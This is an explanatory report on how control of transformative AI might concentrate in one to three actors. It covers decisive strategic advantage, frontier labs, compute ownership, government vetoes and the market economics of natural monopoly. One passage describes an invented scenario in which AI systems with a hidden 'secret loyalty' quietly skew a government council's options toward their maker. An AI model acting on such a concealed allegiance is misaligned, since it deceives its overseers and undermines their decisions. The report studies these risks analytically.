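# Control of transformative AI by one to three actors, and winner-take-all dynamics

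## What would control by one to three actors mean?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Already, only a few organisations can get enough money and computer chips to build the most capable systems, so researchers have begun to ask what would happen if one, two or three actors controlled transformative AI. An actor here is a person, company, state or alliance that can make and carry out decisions about AI as one unit. Some researchers expect such control to result from market competition or from sudden, rapid progress in one laboratory, while others doubt that it will happen.

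The terms used to discuss concentrated control of AI come from philosophy, economics and military strategy, and people often use one term for several different situations. Some of the disagreement about concentrated AI is about what these terms mean.

### The basic terms

This report follows the definition of transformative AI in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition depends on a system's effects, so a system that fell short of people in many respects would count if it remade the economy, while a brilliant system that nobody deployed would not. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition think it describes a much smaller change, such as the "fourth industrial revolution". Muehlhauser charted six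 measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that AI's effects at the time, even on business and mass surveillance, fell far short of that standard.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of model size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. There is no consensus on the definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rivals, including one that reserves the term for models dangerous enough to threaten public safety and one that dismisses it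 as hype. The term matters for questions of control because "frontier" is relative, unlike "transformative". One company could hold the whole frontier for a year before AI transformed anything, and thousands of people or organizations could have transformative systems that were no longer at the frontier.

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper illustrates this pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, with three months between the launch of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. At that speed, a competitor a few months behind would be as far behind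 as one that trails by years at the normal pace.

In a winner-take-all contest, a small advantage brings nearly the whole prize. Many markets fall somewhere between a patent race, which works this way, and the restaurant trade, which does not. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, cites economic work on "winners-take-most" outcomes, in which new technologies have given dominant firms more market power without eliminating all their competitors.

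The strategic terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that it depends on the opposition: a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction, the EA Forum entry adds, because a would-be ruler may have to be safe from any counter-attack. A state with nuclear missiles can threaten to ruin another nuclear power without being able to govern it. (The research organisation RAND uses a milder term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance.)

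A singleton is a possible result of such a lead. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted would qualify. The definition doesn't specify who or what holds this power, or how people are treated.

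"Hyperconcentration" is sometimes used for the whole subject, but it has no settled source or definition. Researchers mostly write about "extreme power concentration" instead. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, apply that term only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Researchers often call the last condition lock-in.

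A less demanding working definition is more useful for asking how such a world might arise. One to three actors control transformative AI when together they can decide what the most capable systems do and who else may use those systems, and nobody else can overrule these actors or do without them. This definition leaves open whether they treat everyone else well and whether their control lasts.

### Four kinds of control

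"Control" itself covers at least four powers. Different actors can hold them, and outsiders have different ways round each.

| Kind of control | What its holder can do | How others can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the models | Choose which abilities and dispositions a system has | Train a rival model, or copy, buy or steal the methods |
| Owning the compute | Choose whose models run, and how many copies | Buy chips and build data centres elsewhere |
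| Deciding who may use the models | Grant, price or refuse access | Turn to another provider or an open-weight model |
| Commanding what the models do | Set the tasks and goals of the systems | Overrule the commander by law, vote or force |

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the leader to others. It happens through imitation, staff moves, sales, theft and the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Running these models still requires compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, and compute does not spread along with the models. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that open-weight models decentralise the model layer while running AI at scale still depends on a handful of chip makers and data-centre owners.

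Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, distinguishes between concentration in who develops AI, who provides it as a service, and who directs what it does. AI can be highly concentrated in one of these respects and highly decentralised in another, so both descriptions can be correct. For example, a few firms might develop every leading model but license them to hundreds of hosts, or a few hosts might serve billions of users who each set their own tasks. In October 2024, Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and, on somewhat weaker evidence, that service provision was consolidating, but that users still had a great deal of say over how the systems were applied.

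One commenter objected that the axes depend on one another, because whoever holds the models or the servers can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected them to do so once AI progress took off. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon has final control over its servers, but it depends on customers' fees and cannot use all the machines itself, so it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law might one day protect AI users as they protect people with bank accounts. Barnett conceded that real control might turn out to have lain elsewhere all along, for example with a government that could nationalise the industry, but regarded this as a mistake about the facts, which the three axes could still describe.

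The objection and the reply probably apply to different periods. Customers restrain a host as long as it needs their money. If a company's AI earned more by working for the company than for customers, the company would lose little by shutting customers out. Users would then lose their control, because it had depended on the company's business model. The result would be exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. A milder version already exists. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that companies deploy some models without releasing them to the public.

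Command is the hardest of the four powers to observe. In an invented scenario in the same guide, the US government places all American AI development under a council of nine. The council is formally in command, but a company called Apex AI, which has only three of the seats, supplies the AI systems that draft the council's proposals and assess its options, and those systems quietly favour Apex. They have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group.

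### The problem of counting

Suppose that three companies in one country build all of the world's frontier AI. They compete for customers and staff and set their own prices, so an economist would count three actors. Then war breaks out, and the government orders all three to make their systems available to the armed forces. If the companies have to obey, the enemy faces one actor, even though the models, chips and market shares haven't changed.

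The number of actors depends on who can command whom, and on which matters. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from a strategy game called Intelligence Rising, attributes the power to steer AI to very few companies "as well as the states that directly govern them". When the organisers tried adding other teams, those that neither had advanced AI research nor directly governed it could do little and rarely changed the outcome. A game reflects its designers' assumptions, so this is weak evidence about the real world, but it illustrates why a list of controllers should include governments as well as companies.

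Formal authority is also not enough to merge several actors into one, because companies can refuse, delay and go to court. A government that needs months of litigation to get its way is not yet a single actor with the companies it regulates. Stead and Hobbs describe the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot for how the risks of concentrated power will appear in practice.

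The number of people in control matters as well as the number of organisations, because power can concentrate within an organisation while the number of actors stays the same. A company of ten thousand employees is one actor, but its managers depend on those employees, who can resign or leak information. 80,000 Hours warns that as AI replaces staff, a very small number of people within an organisation could come to wield all of its power.

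### Few sellers, a lasting lead and unchecked power

Writers on AI often shift, without saying so, between three claims that each need their own evidence: that the market has few sellers, that one actor has a lead that others cannot close, and that a few people hold unchecked power.

A market can have few sellers without having a permanent leader. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners, and neither has gained an unassailable lead. High costs can keep newcomers out while the established firms continue to overtake one another. A lead becomes unassailable only if something makes it grow. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes one possible mechanism, a loop in which data, computing power and talent yield better products, better products win customers, and the larger market share brings in more of all three resources. Automated AI research is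 another possible mechanism. Both are claims about how AI works, so they can't be tested just by counting sellers.

An unassailable lead in AI does not amount to unchecked power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) breaks what it calls the dominance doctrine into steps. First, automated research gives the leader in AI a gap that only widens. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that give it a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, it uses that advantage, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme. Someone could accept that the gap would keep widening but doubt that it would lead to such weapons. The doctrine also assumes that the operators can keep a superintelligent system under control, which many researchers dispute. Even if every step succeeded, the victor might be a state whose elections, courts and free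 press limit what its leaders can do. 80,000 Hours adds that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so a group that seized even the most powerful government might still be far from controlling all of them.

Unchecked power can also arise when no one leads in AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fire when told to, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and all of these people can refuse. If AI systems do their jobs, rulers no longer need their cooperation. The LessWrong map of the field treats this as the main cause of concentration and a runaway lead as something that amplifies it, since automation shifts power towards those who command the machines even when many AI powers compete. For example, fifty companies could sell AI to a hundred governments, and a handful of people could still rule each country without having to listen to anyone else.

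Whether concentrated power ends in disaster is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that a full account must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It does not treat wide diffusion as automatically safe either.

### How the idea developed

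In a 2006 philosophy journal paper that grew out of informal remarks from 2002, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. AI was one of several possible routes. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up.

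Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the focus and devoted a chapter to whether the front-runner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The answer depended largely on speed. The first project might finish before its rivals had begun if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, but if that took decades, several projects would probably get there together. An online reading group discussed the chapter that October under Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), where Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo both commented. Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not come from one system that quickly gained a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo's *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, published the same year, replied to the gradualists that slower progress could still produce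 such an advantage. Richard Ngo later proposed replacing the contrast between fast and slow with a spectrum from concentrated progress, within one organisation in one country, to progress distributed over many. Barnett proposed his three axes in response.

Meanwhile, concern had widened from AI taking over to include what its owners might do with it. The 2022 survey of long-term impacts raised the possibility that a relatively small group could use AI to subjugate the rest of the world for a long time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) devoted a section to concentration of power and warned that small groups might lock in their control through surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons.

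From 2025 on, this became a field with its own literature, including detailed work on how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a challenge distinct from alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. People worried about concentrated power see a danger in the reliable obedience that people worried about rogue AI want, because it would let a few operators manage without everyone else. The field was still small in September 2025, when 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and a single public round of grants, worth $4 million.

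## Who controls frontier AI now?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the highest-ranked AI models of late 2026. None of them held all four kinds of control over those models, so the number of actors depends on which layer of the industry one counts. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all the chips they use. Google designs and owns chips on a huge scale, but its models were well behind for much of the summer. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

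### The leading models

The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When the firm introduced a new version of the index on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's best model had 50. Google took first place the next day with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and retook the lead with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). By November 17 OpenAI was second with GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its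 release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the index, as Fortune reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and a flagship model that its chief executive had promised for June had still not appeared. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first. The top-ranked model also doesn't suit every customer. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per index task, about four times as much as Neon, which is only four points behind.

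The three companies are so close that which one leads also depends on the choice of tests. On an earlier version of the index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) treated as Google's return to the top three. On the October version, the same model was seven points behind Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

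### The gap to open-weight models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are further behind. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among them on the index, at 46 points, but its maker had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32. That was 26 points behind the index's leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

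The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on the new one. Because the tests changed, the wider gap is not evidence that open-weight developers suddenly fell further behind. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on tests with private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train on. The old scores may have overstated the abilities of models whose developers had prepared for public tests. The new version also added scientific research tasks, which open-weight models do badly. Kimi scored 34% on these, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's coding tests.

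Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shared first place in April, scored 30 on the version of the index in use at the end of September. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on that version, so the frontier had moved by about four points a month. At that pace, Kimi was very roughly three months behind and the downloadable models about six. Points may not be equivalent across versions of the index, so the real lag could be shorter or much longer.

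### Models that the public cannot use

Public rankings can only compare models that their makers let outsiders test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest of these could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

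The report matters for counting the actors at the frontier because the companies may rank differently on their unreleased models than they do on the index. Outsiders can't tell whether one company has a large hidden lead or all three have unreleased models of similar strength. The public race, in which first place changes hands within two weeks, may therefore be a poor guide to how close the companies are.

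Developers also decide which customers get which abilities. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, so for a time the public could see the top-ranked model on a leaderboard but not use it. Anthropic sells a single underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This arrangement is a mild form of exclusive access, and there are safety reasons for it.

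### Chips

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design the chips that provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, but produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

Nvidia leads the market for chips that anyone can buy. Google is the main exception to its dominance among big buyers. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that around three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, while the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia.

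Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Either TSMC or ASML could slow the whole industry by stopping deliveries, but they could not easily use that power to control AI, because they have no frontier models of their own, depend on the same few customers for revenue, and must obey the export rules of several governments.

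### Who owns compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic therefore depends for chips on Google, which develops competing models. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to move this compute to research.

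To compare layers like these, economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They take each firm's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the calculation is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. The biggest firm here has four times the share of the smallest but adds sixteen times as much to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the "effective number" of actors, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example it is 10,000 ÷ 3,000, or 3.3, so these four firms are about as concentrated as three equal ones. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, or its effective number is below about 5.6.

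Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The shares below are calculated as if those five were the whole market.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
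| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The index is 2,219 and the effective number is 4.5. The underlying estimates are uncertain, but this doesn't change the result much. Google DeepMind's true figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. If it were 2.5 million and the other estimates were right, the effective number would be 4.1.

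The choice of market matters more. The calculation leaves out Chinese developers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to uses outside frontier labs. Including more users would reduce each of the five developers' shares. The index also treats the five as independent. If Anthropic had to follow Google's wishes because it rents Google's chips, the two would count as one actor and the effective number would fall to 3.1. That would overstate Anthropic's dependence, since it has Amazon's chips as an alternative, but the formula cannot represent partial dependence. If the US government could command all five, the effective number would be one.

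A share of compute also does not translate directly into a share of ability. Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and eleven months later its model was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Either Anthropic used its chips better or it caught up on chips in the meantime. Shares of compute can shift quickly, since OpenAI alone roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025.

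### Capital spending

Only a few companies can pay for compute on this scale. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

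Capital spending is straining even the richest of these companies. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026) reports that Alphabet had capital spending of $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, its second negative quarter in a row. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after paying for investments such as data centres. Alphabet can borrow or draw on savings for a while, but investors can object, and its share price fell by more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading on the evening of the results.

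A developer can rent data centres instead of building them, but renting is still expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A newcomer to the frontier would have to raise similar sums and find a provider with spare chips, and several providers are competitors. Competitors do rent to each other if the price is high enough, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

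### What governments can command

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), although the president's executive order on testing models disclaims any licensing requirement.

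The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Stead and Hobbs called a warning shot, went more slowly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explained that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still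 stood in mid-November.

Both cases involve a power to block. The government could take a model off the market for nineteen days and punish a supplier that set conditions. Neither case shows that the government could make Anthropic build a particular system, hand over a model's weights or train Claude to obey military orders, though it might acquire such powers in a war. For now, the US government and the companies each have a partial veto over what the other can do with frontier AI, and judges have some say over both.

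### China's position

China has several developers near the frontier, and no single company leads. Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 come from three separate companies, and Alibaba and Tencent also build large models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

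The Chinese companies have less freedom in choosing chips. They use Huawei's Ascend chips and weaker versions of Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with US export controls. They can also rent cloud computing abroad. Epoch AI groups all Chinese owners into one category, so its published estimates don't show how concentrated ownership is within China. The category excludes smuggled chips, so the estimates probably understate the Chinese total. Epoch AI warns that the category does not mean government ownership.

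The Chinese state has a formal version of the veto that Washington improvised. Since 2023 its rules on generative AI have required a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company would have much less hope of winning against its own government, so it makes more sense to count China as one actor in a confrontation than to count the United States as one. Open weights limit Beijing's control, because it cannot recall a model that foreigners have already downloaded.

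### How many actors are there?

| Layer | Who matters most | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leading public models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Compute used by leading US developers | The same three, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5, or 4.5 by effective number |
| Ownership of compute | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 5 with 71% |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 5, with Nvidia the main outside supplier |
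| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 1 |
| States that can block a leading developer at home | United States, China | 2 |

Google is the only company in each of the first four rows, but it has still fallen to tenth place in models. The three leading developers do not yet meet the working definition of control by one to three actors, because the US government can overrule them and two of them cannot run their models without someone else's chips. The two governments come closer to meeting it, but only the US government has authority over the leading models, and US courts are still deciding how far that authority extends.

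## Do AI markets favour a single winner?

High training costs favour a market with few sellers, but no AI company has yet turned an early lead into lasting dominance. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's sales stopped growing that autumn.

In September 2023, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek circulated *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, which found a strong tendency towards concentration in the market for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its competitors. Fourteen months later, in a revised version titled *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted sixteen laboratories that had surpassed the original GPT-4. They described the competition as fierce but warned that the market could still tip towards one firm, as the markets for search engines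 and social networks had after years of rivalry.

### Training costs and natural monopoly

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, and running it costs little compared with what customers pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) puts the company's revenue for those six months at $16.3 billion. Anthropic therefore spent less than 19 cents on compute to serve customers for each dollar of revenue.

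When one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more could, economists call the market a natural monopoly. Suppose that a model costs $12 billion to train and $1 per task to run. Customers want 6 billion tasks and will pay up to $6 for each. If the sellers split the market equally, the price at which they break even is:

running cost + (number of sellers × training cost ÷ total tasks)

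| Sellers | Tasks per seller | Training cost per task | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 billion | $2 | $3 |
| 2 | 3 billion | $4 | $5 |
| 3 | 2 billion | $6 | $7 |

Three sellers cannot all survive, because they would need to charge $7 and nobody will pay that. Two could each make a profit at $6, but only if they don't undercut each other.

Suppose one firm has trained its model and charges $6. A second firm trains an equally good model and charges $5.90. The first has already spent its $12 billion and can't get it back, so it gains from any sale above $1 and cuts its price to $5.80. The second firm is now in the same position and cuts again. The price falls towards $1, and both firms lose almost everything they spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If a newcomer expects this, it will stay out, and the first firm can go on charging $6.

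Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to Bertrand competition, since many observers believed prices barely covered running costs. Yet companies kept entering. One reason is that models differ, so a company can charge more than its running costs to customers who prefer its model. Another is that models go out of date within months. Established firms must then pay to train new ones, so a newcomer aiming at the next generation faces competitors that have not yet spent that money either. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in 2023, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

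The number of sellers that can survive also depends on how fast the market grows. If demand in the example doubled to 12 billion tasks, the market could support five sellers at $6. If training costs then tripled to $36 billion, it could support only one. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster, and this is still the main uncertainty in the argument for natural monopoly. The stakes are unusually high because one model can write code, edit documents and give health advice, so the same firm could win in many industries at once.

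### User data, chips and talent

A developer can learn from how people use its model, for example from whether programmers keep the code it suggests. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. This loop helped make Google's search engine dominant, but it is probably weaker for AI models, because user data is not the main source of their improvement. The economist Joshua Gans has also shown that the loop can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. For example, a company with a million examples may learn more from the next million than one with a billion. Unlike members of a social network, chatbot users also gain little from other people's use of the same product.

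Access to chips gives large firms a clearer advantage. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. It has since committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A newcomer that can't credibly commit to years of such spending would have to pay the higher short-term price or find a backer that can make the commitment for it.

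Compute also attracts talent. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments alongside other good researchers, so a new laboratory has to pay them extra to move. Large companies can also absorb a smaller competitor's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. But employees can leave the market leader too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now earns more than OpenAI.

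### Ownership across layers

A company that owns several layers of the industry can favour its own products. It might give its own laboratory new chips first, or build its model into office software that millions of people already use. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI has since found other suppliers.

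Anthropic spreads its purchases more widely. Its draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, according to Parekh. All three would lose a great deal of revenue by cutting Anthropic off, but losing the chips would harm Anthropic more.

Owning shares in a laboratory does not necessarily bring control over it. Under the share structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a class of stock held mainly by strategic business partners generally has no votes. As a supplier, Google could still put pressure on Anthropic.

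### Copies in place of employees

Wei Dai gave a different reason to expect very large organisations. Many industries have economies of scale, but companies usually stop growing because people are hard to coordinate. Ten employees form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950. Employees also have their own aims, so a company must monitor them, settle their disputes and guard against managers who hide bad news.

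*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) describes a company whose workers are all copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, and share the chief executive's aims. The costs of conflicting aims would almost disappear, and the company could grow far larger than companies can today. Merged companies could also supply one another at cost, whereas separate monopolies would each add a profit margin. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy. A country might foresee this, put all its productive resources under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

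Rose Hadshar, who researches power concentration, was unsure that the economies of scale would be so large. Several specialised systems might do better than a single one, as they often do in AI today. An economy run by copies might also be less inventive, and all the copies would share the same flaws. Hadshar's main reply was that the argument leads to extreme concentration only if one actor also has much better AI than everyone else. If many countries have similar systems, each can reorganise itself in the same way, and none gains an advantage.

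The reply is a convincing objection to one country's dominance, but it is less reassuring about concentration within each country, where several hundred companies might merge into a few even if no AI was better than any other. Dai also assumes that the copies reliably share the chief executive's aims. Even if they did, that would remove only the costs that come from conflicting aims. The copies would still have to find out what customers want and pass information to one another.

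### Switching, copying and price cuts

Most business customers reach a model over the internet through a standard interface, so they can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code and testing the result. Switching is harder when the model is part of a company's routine work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had 54% of the market for AI coding in businesses, where it was built into the systems that test and release software. PitchBook expected half of any lead on benchmarks to disappear within six to twelve months, but expected switching to remain difficult.

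Buyers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised companies to resist long contracts and to consider more than one model. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, go further and propose "routers", programs that send each question to whichever model is most suitable. Several of them work for a company that develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but the arithmetic can be favourable. On Amazon's own coding test, its new open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of tasks against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Suppose that Opus costs $10 per task and Ergo $1. A buyer who tries Ergo first, and sends only the failures to Opus, pays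 on average:

$1 + (35% × $10) = $4.50

The buyer solves at least as many tasks as with Opus alone, for less than half the price, and Anthropic loses 65% of the work. This works only when the buyer can tell that an answer is wrong. Software tests often make that easy for code, but errors in a legal opinion may be hard to spot.

Competitors can also copy a leader's model through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. They get some of the benefit of the leader's research for the price of the queries. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes this as one case of a general problem, which is that information is so cheap to copy that competition pushes its price towards zero. Leaders can respond by hiding a model's reasoning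 or blocking suspicious customers. Vincent and colleagues also doubt that copying spreads power very far, because a firm may need a lot of capital to profit from a model it can download for free.

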